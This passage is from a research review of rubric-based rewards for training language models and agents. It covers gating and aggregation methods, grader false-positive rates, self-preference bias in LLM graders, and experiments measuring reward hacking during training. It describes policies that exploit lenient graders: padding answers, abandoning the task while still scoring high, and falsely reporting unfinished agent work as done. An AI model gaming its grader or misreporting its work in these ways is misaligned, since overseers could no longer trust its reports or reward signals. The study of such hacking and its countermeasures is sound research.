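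This study has the best controls of the five for comparing aggregation rules. Lv and colleagues kept the starting model, training data, rubrics, grader and number of rollouts fixed, and the hard gates used the same graphs as GEAR. The table gives average scores over benchmarks for medical answers, writing and legal reasoning, from three training runs each:

| Starting model | Sum | Hard gates | GEAR |
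|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 66.4 | 64.0 | 72.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 66.6 | 64.1 | 73.9 |

The hard gates did worse than the sum on all three benchmarks with both models. The ranking was the same with the benchmarks' own graders. On HealthBench, randomly rewired graphs scored slightly below the plain sum, so the improvement comes from sensible dependencies, not just from lowering some scores.

Part of GEAR's gain is available without a graph. When Lv and colleagues wrote the conditions into the criteria and added the scores, the average over both models rose from 66.5 to 70.2, compared with 73.3 for GEAR. This is a much simpler first step for a developer who writes rubrics by hand.

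The result against hard gates deserves some caution because the gates in the experiment seem to have been very strict. When the parent and child both scored at least 0.5, the hard gates kept only 19% of the child's credit on average. A gate that opened at 0.5 and checked only the immediate parent would have kept all the credit for any child with one parent, which describes 70% of the dependent criteria. Either the threshold was much higher than 0.5 or failures further up the graph closed many of the gates. GEAR kept 27% of the credit in the same cases. The difference was larger on 300 human-labelled cases, at 65% for GEAR and 23% for the hard gates.

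The study is strong evidence against long chains of strict gates that rely on a small grader (here an 8B model), but weaker evidence against a single gate on a reliable signal, such as a test suite. It is also compatible with the apparently conflicting ProRubric result, because ProRubric's grader judged each group as a whole. The hard gates here combined separate verdicts, so one mistake near the top of a graph could remove the credit for everything below it.

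### Rejecting whole groups of rollouts

A gate can also exclude a whole group of rollouts from training. *Direct Reasoning Optimization* (Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) uses such a gate to control a reward from the policy's own probabilities. It trains models to write reasoning followed by a single answer, on tasks such as revising a scientific paragraph in response to a reviewer.

Each task comes with a good reference answer. The reward, called R3, measures how likely the model finds this reference after the reasoning in a given rollout:

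$$r_i = \sum_j v_j\,\pi(y_j \mid \text{task, reasoning}_i, \text{earlier reference tokens}), \qquad v_j \propto e^{\omega\sigma_j}$$

Here $y_j$ is the $j$-th token of the reference, $\sigma_j$ measures how much that token's probability varies between rollouts, and $\omega$ sets how strongly this variation counts. The method also clips very high and very low probabilities. In a long reference, the probability of most tokens changes little with the reasoning, so the weights $v_j$ emphasize the few tokens whose probability depends on it.

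R3 can rank the rollouts in a group even if all of them are useless. In one run without gates, the policy stopped revising the paragraphs and still received high rewards. The rubric prevents such updates. For each task, the reference version of the policy writes a few yes-or-no criteria, keeps those that the reference answer satisfies, and marks the rollouts. A group counts only if it passes two checks:

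1. At least one rollout meets each criterion.
2. Each rollout in the top quarter by R3 meets at least 60% of the criteria.

If either check fails, the policy does not train on that group, but the task returns later in training. At the main settings, the checks rejected 20% of groups in paragraph revision and 10% in medicine. The criteria never add points to the reward, so the policy cannot raise its reward by meeting the easy ones.

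For the first two tasks in the table, the figures are win rates against the model before training, so 50 means no change. The contract task has fixed labels and uses an F1 score:

| Reward | Paragraph revision | Medical answers | Contract review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rubric score alone | 55.9 | 53.4 | 75.4 |
| R3 alone | 57.8 | 54.2 | 80.6 |
| R3 with group rejection | 61.6 | 56.1 | 80.8 |

The last two rows differ only in the gate, which added 3.8 and 1.9 points on the open-ended tasks. It added little on contracts, where the answers are structured data and useful criteria are harder to write. The first row is less directly comparable because it uses a different type of rubric, which changes during training.

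Xu and colleagues also added a graded rubric score to R3 and left everything else unchanged. This did worse than the gate on both open-ended tasks, and the policy again stopped revising paragraphs. If no rollout revises anything, the rubric scores are nearly equal and mostly cancel within the group, so R3 determines the update.

This result supports keeping a rubric as a condition when the main reward can be high for worthless answers. It does not show that rejecting a whole group is better than multiplying each rollout's reward by its own gate, since both would stop the update when every rollout fails. The two methods differ when only some rollouts in a group fail. Multiplication would give a failing rollout zero reward and discourage it, while the group check either keeps that rollout's R3 reward or discards the whole group, including the good rollouts. Agent rollouts take a lot of compute,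 so discarding a fifth of the groups would waste a substantial amount.

### Ties and fixed weights

Gates address a weakness of sums, which let one criterion make up for another. A separate weakness is that yes-or-no marks produce many ties. Five equally weighted criteria allow only six scores, so a group of eight rollouts must contain at least one tie. Two rollouts that each meet three of the five criteria get the same reward even if they meet different ones.

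Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, see a related fault in the weights. A weight expresses how much a criterion matters, but not how well it separates the current rollouts. If the policy meets an important criterion every time, that criterion has a large weight and provides no information. Their method, Rubric Response Theory, borrows a statistical model from educational testing, in which questions differ in difficulty and in how well they distinguish strong students from weak ones. The probability that a rollout of quality $z$ meets criterion $j$ is

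$$P_j(z) = \Phi\big(a_j\,(z-b_j)\big)$$

where $b_j$ is the criterion's difficulty, $a_j$ is how sharply it separates good rollouts from bad ones, and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. A small network predicts $a_j$ and $b_j$ from the text of the task and criterion, and training updates it as the policy changes. The reward is the value of $z$ that best explains all the verdicts together, given a prior assumption that quality is normally distributed around zero.

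For example, suppose three criteria have difficulties of −1, 0 and 1, all with $a_j = 1$, and the prior variance is 1. A rollout that meets the two easier criteria gets a reward of about 0.34, and one that meets the two harder ones gets about 0.25. The weighted sum would give them equal scores. Under this model, failing an easy criterion is strong evidence of low quality, and here it outweighs the evidence of high quality from meeting a hard one. A developer may disagree with this, particularly if the hard criterion is the one that matters.

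With a logistic curve, the model ranks rollouts by a weighted sum with learned weights, $\sum_j a_j c_j$, where $c_j$ is 1 for a met criterion and 0 otherwise. With the normal curve, which has a similar shape, the effect of each verdict depends on the others, so the model does more than reweight the criteria. In a test with every $a_j$ set to 1, the normal curve separated 83% of tied pairs on medical tasks and 39% on scientific ones, while the logistic curve separated none.

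Separating ties helps only if the new order is right, because GRPO divides by the spread of rewards and can turn a tiny difference into a full-sized advantage. There is little evidence that the new order is right. Yazdani and colleagues hid one verdict at a time and tested how well the others predicted which rollouts had met that criterion. Their model and a plain average of the other verdicts each ranked a rollout that met the criterion above one that didn't 65.8% of the time. The model predicted clearly better than the average across different criteria, where knowing their difficulty helps, but GRPO compares rollouts on the same task.

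In training, Yazdani and colleagues changed only the reward and kept the data, starting model, grader and GRPO settings fixed. When they trained Qwen3.5-4B to write single answers, the share of criteria met was 1.7 points higher with the alternative reward than with the weighted sum, and 2.8 to 5.6 points higher on hard criteria in medicine and science. Each condition had one training run, so the difference could partly be chance. The measure also resembles the coverage score that rose in the ProRubric experiment while the answers got worse. Meeting another criterion always increases the alternative reward, so a policy can still make up for a missed decision by meeting easier criteria.

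The method may be more useful for reducing the amount of grading. It can estimate which unmarked criteria would be most informative about the current rollouts, so that the grader marks only those. With half the criteria marked, the average score stayed within 0.1 points of the fully graded weighted sum. Halving the grading would matter when the grader has to reread an agent's long trajectory for every criterion, but the result would first have to be reproduced on agent tasks.

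## Measurements of grader error and self-preference

A grader can get a criterion wrong in two ways. A false positive is a pass for a criterion that the attempt does not meet, and a false negative is a fail for one that it does. In the Vienna task, a grader that believes rollout D's claim to have booked the trip produces a false positive. One that overlooks the step where rollout A adds up the taxes produces a false negative. The false positive rate is the share of unmet criteria that the grader passes, and the false negative rate is the share of met criteria that it fails. (Some papers use the terms the other way round. In *Catching One in Five* (2026), on agents that handle customers' transactions, a false negative is a defect that the grader missed, which is a false positive here.)

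Accuracy alone can be misleading. If attempts meet 90% of their criteria, a grader that marks every criterion as met is 90% accurate but has a false positive rate of 100%.

False positives usually matter more than false negatives once a policy trains against the grader. Suppose 1% of rollouts report unfinished work as finished, and the grader always accepts these reports. On a fixed set of rollouts, the rate of these errors stays at 1%. In training, those rollouts receive high rewards, so the policy makes false reports more often and the error rate rises. False negatives tend to become less frequent, because training discourages the behaviour that the grader wrongly rejects, and the policy can often meet the criterion in another way. The exception is a strict gate, where one false negative removes the whole reward.

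In all the studies below, the graders scored fixed outputs, so the results show how accurate a grader is before any policy has trained against it. The next section covers error rates during training, including those Scale AI's researchers measured.

### Accuracy on agent trajectories

*Odysseys* (Jang, Koh and colleagues, 2026) tests a checklist grader against human judgments on long web tasks, such as comparing products across several shops. Each task has 3 to 12 criteria. The grader, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, sees every action and screenshot and judges one criterion at a time. Human annotators marked the same criteria for 120 attempts by Claude Opus 4.6. For comparison, the researchers also ran an older grader that gives the whole attempt a single pass or fail.

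The paper reports accuracy, precision and recall, from which one can calculate the two error rates:

| What the grader decides | Accuracy | False positive rate | False negative rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each criterion | 92.3% | 19% | 4% |
| Whole attempt, a pass only if every criterion passes | 92.6% | 13% | 3% |
| Whole attempt, one overall verdict | 75.2% | 17% | 30% |

The checklist grader was right 92% of the time but passed nearly one in five unmet criteria. Its overall accuracy was still high because the attempts met about three quarters of the criteria. The checklist improves on the overall verdict mostly by producing fewer false negatives. The difference in false positives, 13% against 17%, amounts to two or three attempts.

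These figures also help determine how many required criteria a gate can have. With six criteria and a false negative rate of 4%, independent errors would block about 22% of flawless attempts. The grader blocked only about 3%, or two attempts, so its false negatives must have been concentrated in attempts that had failed some other criterion anyway. That is encouraging for gates, although the evidence is only two blocked attempts. It is more worrying that the gate would have passed 13% of the attempts that should have earned nothing.

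Jang, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *MyPCBench*, use the same grading method for 184 tasks on a simulated personal computer and cite the *Odysseys* audit as evidence that the method is reliable. The audit's results may not apply to *MyPCBench*, because its agents can also use a command line, and GPT-5.5 did so for 52% of its actions. The grader receives one line per action and the screenshots, so it may miss what a command returned.

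*AdaRubric* (Ding, 2026) instead reports how well its scores correlate with human marks. A language model writes roughly five criteria for each type of task, with a description of every score from 1 to 5. GPT-4o then scores each step of a trajectory on each criterion and judges how relevant the step is to that criterion. The final score is a weighted average. Three annotators marked 300 pairs of trajectories from each of three benchmarks.

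The headline correlation of 0.79 was measured on WebArena, a set of web tasks, after a filter removed trajectories with a low score on any criterion. The filter kept 61.5% of the pairs. Without it, the correlation was 0.71 in the comparison of filters and 0.74 to 0.75 elsewhere in the paper. A baseline that made as many model calls but used generic criteria (helpfulness, fluency and safety) reached 0.68, so the advantage of task-specific criteria is probably 0.03 to 0.07. The abstract reports an advantage of 0.15 because it compares the filtered result with a single direct judgment by GPT-4.

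Ding also compared the scores with test results on 300 software trajectories. The correlation was 0.72 without the filter and 0.77 with it. This comparison is useful because test results don't depend on anyone's opinion. But a correlation does not give the error rate for a criterion, and it would be the same if the grader added a point to every score. The correlation can also be high because the grader recognizes which tasks went badly overall, while GRPO needs the grader to distinguish between several attempts at the same task.

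### Long trajectories, missing steps and screenshots

Some errors are unavoidable because the grader never sees the relevant step. In *trajectory-judge*, Mohammadi (2026) built a simulated support desk and inserted a fault into one step of each correct run by a scripted agent. Four types of fault left the final reply unchanged. A 14-billion-parameter grader that read only the request and the reply flagged 34% to 76% of the runs with these faults, depending on the type.

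The grader could not have detected these faults, even though it flagged some of the faulty runs, because its input was identical to that of the clean runs. It must therefore have flagged the clean runs just as often. Mohammadi recommends subtracting the flag rate on the clean originals from the flag rate on the faulty copies, which gives zero here. When told to check each step, the same model flagged every fault of these four types and none of 100 clean runs. Faults in real trajectories are surely less clear-cut, but this result is a strong reason to give the grader the steps.

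The steps a grader needs to see depend on the criterion. One screenshot may be enough to confirm that a Vienna hotel booking covers three nights. But if the log leaves out the start of the conversation, the grader can't tell whether the user never consented to a payment or consented in the part that was cut. An agent can also meet a criterion at step 40 and undo the work at step 90, which counts as a failure under the grader's instructions in *MyPCBench*.

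*OSWorld-Pro* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested graders on much longer records. Annotators spent more than 5,000 hours labelling every step of agents' attempts at 305 desktop tasks. The graders received each attempt in a single request, which could include hundreds of screenshots. Only OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models could process requests that large, while Claude, Gemini and open models returned errors.

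For every step, the grader had to identify the subgoal that the agent was working on. It also had to decide whether the subgoal was feasible at that point, and whether the step made progress or completed it. The scores below give "yes" and "no" labels equal importance, however rare one of them is, and 100 is perfect:

| Grader | Subgoal identified | Feasible | Progress | Completed | Cost per attempt |
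|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 98.4 | 91.6 | 94.1 | 97.6 | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, maximum reasoning | 97.0 | 61.9 | 74.7 | 94.3 | $0.82 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, maximum reasoning | 97.7 | 58.9 | 52.8 | 93.3 | $0.05 |

Even the cheap model is nearly as good as a person at recognizing a completed subgoal, so length alone does not make a grader inaccurate. Progress is much harder to judge, and most step-level rewards depend on it. Wang and colleagues describe an edit that adds a needed function but introduces a bug, which an annotator could reasonably label as progress or not. Human annotators also agreed with each other less on progress and feasibility, but still far more than the graders agreed with them.

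The graders also overestimated how many subgoals were feasible. People labelled subgoals as infeasible 15.3% of the time, compared with 9.7% for Sol without reasoning and 5.1% with maximum reasoning. More reasoning improved most of Sol's other scores but widened this gap. An agent that correctly reports that a menu option does not exist could therefore lose reward for giving up.

Hallucinations seem to be another difficult case. In *Beyond Final Answers* (2026), a grader and a human reviewer independently checked 224 trajectories from industrial workflows for hallucinations. Agreement was only 64.9% in one pool and 59.7% in the other. Ding examined 50 cases in which *AdaRubric* and people disagreed. The main causes were yes-or-no goals at the end of a long attempt (32%), unwritten conventions of the field (28%), and ambiguous tool or screen outputs (24%). Developers can fix the second cause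 by writing the convention into the criterion, but the other two are harder to fix.

Human judgments are also an imperfect standard. In *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026), nine graduate students judged whether phone agents had succeeded in 931 attempts. Any two of them agreed 88.4% of the time before discussing their differences. If a grader agrees with a single annotator 88% of the time on such data, the 12% disagreement may be only weak evidence of grader error.

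### Self-preference when a program knows the answer

A grader that favours models from its own family is hard to distinguish from one that correctly recognizes their better work. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, separate the two with criteria that a program can check. The criteria came from IFEval, which has 541 prompts with instructions such as "no commas", and from the 5,685 tests in LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark. Twelve models from five families wrote answers, and the same twelve graded all the answers.

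The comparison uses only criteria that the program has found to be unmet, so every pass is an error, however good the rest of the answer is. For each grader, Pombal and colleagues then calculate

$$\text{ratio} = \frac{\text{false positive rate on the grader's own outputs}}{\text{average false positive rate on outputs from other families}}$$

A generally lenient grader has a high rate in both places, so leniency alone gives a ratio of 1. A ratio of 1.5 means the grader is 50% more likely to pass an unmet criterion when the answer is its own. Half of the twelve graders were above 1.5 on LiveCodeBench. The table gives the ratios for the largest model of each family, and the third column shows what happened when these five voted:

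| Grader | IFEval | LiveCodeBench | LiveCodeBench, majority of five | HealthBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.47 | 20.15 | 4.18 | 1.54 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.98 | 1.78 | 1.29 | 0.93 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 1.12 | 1.34 | 0.48 | 0.71 |
| Qwen3 235B | 1.30 | 0.83 | 0.95 | 1.12 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 1.08 | 1.03 | 0.41 | 1.10 |

GPT-5's ratio of 20 partly reflects its accuracy. It was right on 97% of all tests, so it probably passed few of the other models' failures, which would make the denominator small and the ratio large. The IFEval results are much less certain. Eleven of the twelve ratios there are above 1, but only two are statistically significantly so.

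To test whether a strong model's mistakes are just subtler and would fool any grader, Pombal and colleagues grouped the programs by how accurately all twelve graders had judged them. GPT-5's ratio was still between 7 and 15 in the three harder groups, and fell to zero only in the easiest group.

Shared blind spots may be part of the explanation. A model that misreads a programming problem will write code for the wrong problem, and as a grader it may misread the problem the same way and approve the code. Favouritism would be an odd word for this, but a policy trained against such a grader would get the same undeserved reward.

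A program can't check HealthBench verdicts, so the reference was a majority vote of five models from different families. Relative to each grader's usual leniency, Gemma 3 4B raised its own score by almost 11 points out of 100, and GPT-5 raised its own by nearly 5. Differences of that size could reverse a ranking of leading models. The Llama graders were stricter with their own answers. The vote included models from each grader's own family, which probably made the measured bias smaller. GPT-5's ratio rose from 1.54 to about 1.67 when its family was excluded from the vote.

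Self-preference on HealthBench was stronger for negative criteria, which describe what an answer should not do, and for topics such as communication and emergency referrals. It was weaker for criteria about following instructions, which are easier to verify. More reasoning did not reduce self-preference either. On IFEval, Claude Sonnet's accuracy rose from 84% to 92% when the researchers set its reasoning effort explicitly, but its self-preference ratio also rose, from 0.98 to about 1.6.

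### Using several graders

The usual remedy is a vote among graders from different families. In the LiveCodeBench column above, the vote significantly reduced the ratio for four of the five models. GPT-5's ratio fell the most, from 20.15 to 4.18, but the group was still about four times as likely to pass GPT-5's failures as those of unrelated models. On IFEval, none of the reductions was statistically significant.

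Voting only removes errors that the graders don't share. Pombal and colleagues looked at criteria that all twelve models had failed, so the correct verdict was always "unmet". The five graders still agreed more than chance would predict, which means they tended to pass the same unmet criteria. A majority vote keeps those errors, and a policy could learn to exploit them.

The paper recommends accurate graders over merely diverse ones, but its regression does not support that advice well. The regression relates a group's average accuracy to its members' individual ratios, not to the ratio of their joint vote. Groups with more accurate members had higher ratios. Self-preference fell when the researchers dropped criteria on which the graders often disagreed. This finding is more practical, because a developer can drop the criteria before training and needs several graders only once. Grading every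 rollout five times would be expensive, particularly for long trajectories.

### Ranking the same medical answer

In medicine, a program usually can't determine which answer is right. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026) therefore compares how different judges score the same answer. Eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Qwen each answered 620 questions from practising doctors. Each model then scored all eight answers to each question from 0 to 5 on five qualities, such as accuracy and completeness, and ranked them without seeing which model wrote each one.

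The main measure of self-preference is the average rank an answer gets from the other seven judges minus its rank from the model that wrote it. If the others rank an answer fourth on average and its author ranks it second, the bias is +2. Writing excellent answers does not raise a model's measured bias, because the other judges rank them highly too.

All eight models favoured their own answers, by 1.22 places on average. GPT-5.6 Sol had the largest bias at 2.94 places, and Qwen3.8-27B the smallest at 0.32. The Qwen models seldom ranked themselves first because their answers came last overall, but they still ranked their own answers higher than the other judges did.

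The researchers then changed the instructions to the judges:

- **No rubric:** On 100 questions, the judges ranked the answers on overall quality without the five scores. The average bias was 1.26 places, practically the same as before.
- **Names shown:** On 200 questions, every answer carried the name of its author. The bias fell from 1.24 to 1.15 places.

Hiding the author's name did not prevent the bias, which was slightly smaller when the name was shown. The judges were probably responding to style, formatting or a familiar way of reasoning.

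Ansari and colleagues found that having judges score five broad qualities before ranking did not make the rankings fairer. Their conclusion that rubric design is not an effective way to control self-preference needs more caution, because the judges did not have to follow their own scores when ranking, and the experiment did not test checklists of specific facts where the verdicts determine the score. Most of the training experiments used that kind of checklist.

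Scores and ranks can show opposite biases in how a model judges its own answers. GPT-5.6 Terra scored its own answers 0.75 points lower than the other judges did, but ranked them 2.22 places higher. This happened because it generally gave lower scores than the other judges, and the gap was larger for its competitors' answers. For training, the relative scores of answers matter more than their absolute level.

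The bias was smaller in 200 simulated consultations, at 0.53 to 0.62 places, and it did not clearly change as the conversations grew from two turns to eight. The consultations are the closest the study comes to testing agents, although the models used no tools. Doctors have not finished reviewing the answers, so some of the preferences could be medically justified.

### When self-preference can distort training

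Under GRPO, all the rollouts in a group come from the same policy, so a grader's general fondness for that policy's family mostly cancels. Suppose the grader wrongly passes a share $f$ of the unmet criteria and wrongly fails a share $n$ of the met ones. A rollout whose true checklist score is $c$ then gets, on average,

$$(1-n)\,c + f\,(1-c) = f + (1-n-f)\,c$$

If $f$ and $n$ are the same for every rollout and $n+f$ is below 1, the scores only shift and shrink, so GRPO's advantages don't change. Self-preference that raises $f$ equally for the whole group therefore doesn't change the expected order of the rollouts, but it makes random grading errors more damaging because it shrinks the real differences between the rollouts' scores.

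A bias that favours only some rollouts does not cancel. In this example, four rollouts have true scores of 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2, and the grader makes no false negatives. In the middle columns, it wrongly passes 20% of the unmet criteria in every rollout. In the last two, it passes 60% of those in the third rollout, which happens to resemble the grader's own style:

| True score | True advantage | Score, equal bias | Advantage | Score, third favoured | Advantage |
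|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | +1.34 | 0.84 | +1.34 | 0.84 | +0.99 |
| 0.6 | +0.45 | 0.68 | +0.45 | 0.68 | +0.11 |
| 0.4 | −0.45 | 0.52 | −0.45 | 0.76 | +0.55 |
| 0.2 | −1.34 | 0.36 | −1.34 | 0.36 | −1.65 |

Training should discourage the third rollout, but the uneven bias turns its advantage positive and moves it ahead of the second. If this happens repeatedly, the policy learns the style.

There is some evidence that the bias varies in this way. Pombal and colleagues asked nine of the graders whether they had written each answer. On LiveCodeBench, the ratio was 1.88 for their own outputs that they recognized and 0.72 for those they did not. Self-preference also grew with output length on LiveCodeBench and HealthBench. Recognition and length can both differ between rollouts of the same policy. But the effect of length is inconsistent, since Ansari and colleagues found less self-preference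 on longer medical answers and more on longer consultations.

Even an equal bias can do harm outside this simple case. If an LLM grader controls a hard gate, a higher false positive rate lets more failed attempts through, and those attempts earn reward that the rejected attempts in their group do not. A bias towards one model family also matters when developers choose fine-tuning examples from attempts by several models, because the grader will tend to select attempts by models from its own family.

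The claim that self-preference harms training is still an inference from fixed outputs. Pombal and colleagues expect self-preference to make policies exploit their graders sooner, but they leave training experiments to future work. A good test would train the same policy twice, once with a grader from its own model family and once with a grader from another, and measure success with a program. The two graders would have to be equally accurate on unrelated models' outputs. The self-graded run in *DRACO* does not meet that condition, because the other grader, GPT-5.4, was also the stronger model.

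## Experiments on grader hacking during training

When the rubric score rises during training, the policy may be improving, or it may only be learning what the grader accepts. Researchers can't tell which from the grader's scores alone, so they need a second measurement that doesn't affect the reward. The main experiments below trained policies to write single answers, not to act as agents.

### One grader for the reward, three to check it

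In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, a Scale AI study, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on about 12,500 medical and 19,800 scientific questions. For each subject, they did one training run with a weak grader, GPT-4o-mini, and one with a stronger grader, GPT-OSS-120B. Every 25 updates, a panel of three newer models from different families (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) graded the policy's answers to 300 test questions against the same rubrics. The reward did not include the panel's grades.

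Before training, the researchers compared several candidate graders with the panel's majority vote:

| Grader | Medicine: agreement | Medicine: wrongly passed | Science: agreement | Science: wrongly passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 92.1% | 4.8% | 92.1% | 5.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 82.9% | 10.3% | 75.8% | 19.8% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B (not used in training) | 61.9% | 37.1% | 67.5% | 31.0% |

The "wrongly passed" figures are shares of all verdicts, while the false positive rate in the previous section was a share of unmet criteria only, which gives higher numbers. The untrained policy met between a quarter and a third of its criteria, so GPT-4o-mini's false positive rate was roughly 14% in medicine and 28% in science, and GPT-OSS-120B's was 7% to 8%.

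### The exploitation rate

To measure what the policy was learning at each stage, Mahmoud and colleagues looked only at criteria that the grader had just started to credit. The exploitation rate is the share of this new credit, by weight, that all three panel members reject:

$$E_t = \frac{\sum_j w_j\,N_j\,J_j}{\sum_j w_j\,N_j}$$

Here $N_j$ is 1 if the grader credits criterion $j$ now but did not at the previous checkpoint, and $J_j$ is 1 if the whole panel rejects it now. An invented example with five criteria:

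| Weight | Grader, update 100 | Grader, update 125 | Panel members who accept it | Counts as |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | no | yes | 3 | new, correct |
| 2 | no | yes | 0 | new, incorrect |
| 1 | no | yes | 1 | new, not counted as incorrect |
| 3 | yes | yes | 0 | old, ignored |
| 1 | yes | no | 0 | lost, ignored |

The new credit has a total weight of 6, of which 2 is incorrect, so the rate is 33%. The large error in the fourth row does not affect the rate because the grader was already making it.

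With the weak grader, the rate rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. By the end, no panel member would have given most of the credit that the policy newly earned. With the strong grader, the rate stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science, with no upward trend. The rate also rose by about 25 points for policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters under the weak medical grader, so a more capable policy didn't avoid the problem.

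Part of the rise may come from chance, which would be less worrying. The policy writes a new answer at every checkpoint, so a criterion can lose credit by chance, regain it at the next checkpoint and count as new. Once real progress slows, these regained criteria make up more of the new credit, and the grader will have credited many of them by mistake.

HealthBench scores, with GPT-4.1 as the grader, provide separate evidence that the weak grader did harm. The medical policy trained under the weak grader rose from 0.214 to 0.293 after 200 updates and then slipped to 0.277, while the one trained under the strong grader ended at 0.316. Hacking therefore erased about a fifth of the first policy's gain.

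The remaining 15% to 28% under the strong grader is harder to interpret. When the researchers compared all the models with human experts on other answers, GPT-OSS-120B did about as well as the panel members, scoring roughly 80 out of 100. Some of its disputed credits may therefore be disagreements between equally good graders. GPT-4o-mini scored 76 in medicine and 75 in science, four to six points lower on the same fixed answers, but training with it had a very different outcome.

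### What the graders got wrong

GPT-5.4 wrote a one-sentence diagnosis of every incorrect new credit, 53,447 in all, and a smaller model sorted the diagnoses into three kinds. The last column applies each kind to the Vienna task:

| Kind of failure | Share | What the grader accepted | Equivalent for the travel agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only part of a compound criterion holds | 36.0% | Several examples, where the criterion required at least three, each with an explanation | The agent added up the price but left out the taxes |
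| The grader fills in something unstated | 34.6% | A recommendation without the required reason for it | The agent presented the options, and the grader assumed that the user had agreed |
| The match is too loose | 29.4% | A related concept instead of the one named | The agent asked the hotel about a room, and the grader counted this as a booking |

GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many of these errors as GPT-OSS-120B, but the mix of error types was nearly the same for both and hardly changed during training. A developer could therefore anticipate these failures, for example by splitting compound criteria. However, the ProRubric experiments showed that a policy can satisfy many small, separate items while giving a worse answer. Writing down a pass condition and examples of failure, as CM2 does, avoids the extra items.

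### A warning signal from the policy's own probabilities

A panel of three frontier models is expensive to consult throughout training. Mahmoud and colleagues also propose a measure that needs no grader, which they call the self-internalization gap:

1. Put the rubric into the policy's prompt and let it write ten answers to each test question.
2. Compute the average log-probability per token that the policy assigns to these answers with the rubric in the prompt.
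3. Compute it again for the same answers without the rubric.
4. Subtract the first figure from the second and average over all answers.

$$\Delta = \text{mean}\big[\,\ell(\text{answer} \mid \text{question}) - \ell(\text{answer} \mid \text{question, rubric})\,\big]$$

The gap is normally negative. If the tokens of an answer have a typical probability of 0.50 with the rubric and 0.40 without it, the gap is $\ln(0.40/0.50) \approx -0.22$. A gap closer to zero means that the policy has become more likely to write without the rubric what it would write with the rubric.

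In all four runs, the gap closely followed the panel's score (correlations of 0.91 to 0.97) and peaked within 100 updates of the score's peak. Under the weak grader, both began to fall or levelled off midway through training, while the grader's score kept rising throughout. In medical runs with policies of three sizes, stopping at the peak of the gap lost at most 0.13% of the panel's reward and stopping at the peak of the grader's score lost 0.45% to 1.81%, so the choice made little difference to the reward in these runs.

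The method depends on the policy writing good answers when it sees the rubric, and here it did so even before training. With the rubric in its prompt, the untrained model scored 0.75 on the medical questions by the panel's standard, while the policy trained under the weak grader never exceeded 0.38 without the rubric. The model could already meet most of the criteria once it knew them. That may not hold for agents, because reading "book the right flights" does not enable a policy to book them.

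### When the grader is right and the answer is worse

A grader can apply every criterion correctly and still reward a worse answer if the rubric omits what makes it worse. To look for this, the researchers had the panel compare answers to 500 questions from the untrained model and the medical policy trained under the strong grader. The judges preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when they had the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when they did not.

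The judges without the rubric also rated each answer from 1 to 7:

| Quality | Untrained | Trained | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 |

These judges had no rubric for the question, but their instructions favoured short answers. The prompt listed conciseness as one of the five qualities and included an instruction to prefer a short, accurate answer to a long list with several errors. The scale for factual correctness was based on the number of errors, not their share, so a longer answer would score lower even if the same proportion of its claims were correct. On HealthBench questions, the same policy's overall rating fell by only 0.24. The direction of the result is probably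 right, but its size depends on the questions and on what the judges were told to value.

Mahmoud and colleagues suspect that the rubrics mostly reward answers for including things. They classified 12,956 criteria from the 500 medical rubrics. Presence criteria, such as "lists at least three symptoms", carried 90.2% of the weight, while absence criteria, which require the answer to avoid something, such as false statements, carried 8.6%. During training, the share of presence criteria that the policy met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, but the share of absence criteria it met fell slightly, from 51.6% to 49.6%. The average answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters.

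For a given question, checkpoints that met more presence criteria also wrote longer answers (a correlation of 0.53) with more false claims (0.20). The share of claims that were false was not correlated with meeting more criteria (−0.01), which suggests that the policy made more errors because it made more claims.

The researchers acknowledge that these correlations don't establish a cause. They also trained only once per set-up and relied on models for the reference verdicts. They didn't add absence criteria and train again, which would have tested the cause more directly. The ProRubric study ran a similar experiment, adding a single criterion on staying in scope, and recovered part of the lost quality.

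A stronger grader also reduced this problem but didn't eliminate it. The overall rating fell by 2.26 in medicine and 1.65 in science under the weak grader, compared with 0.95 and 0.31 under the strong one.

### Hiding part of the rubric at each update

Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, found the same divergence with newer policies. The study also comes partly from Scale AI, so it isn't an independent replication. GPT-4o-mini again supplied the reward, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 checked it on questions from other benchmarks. With an 8B policy in medicine, the score Sonnet gave peaked at 31.2% around update 240 and then declined, while GPT-4o-mini's rose to 72%. In science, the score from Sonnet fell by more than 21 points from its peak. GPT-4o-mini's errors were almost all too lenient, and it failed at most 3.1% of the criteria that Sonnet passed.

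To counter this, they leave a random 30% to 50% of the criteria out of the reward at each update. Every answer in a group is scored on the same remaining criteria, so the scores stay comparable. A stock phrase that satisfies one generic criterion earns nothing when that criterion is left out. On average, dropping criteria doesn't change the direction of the reward. It only adds noise, mostly to answers whose advantage depends on a single criterion.

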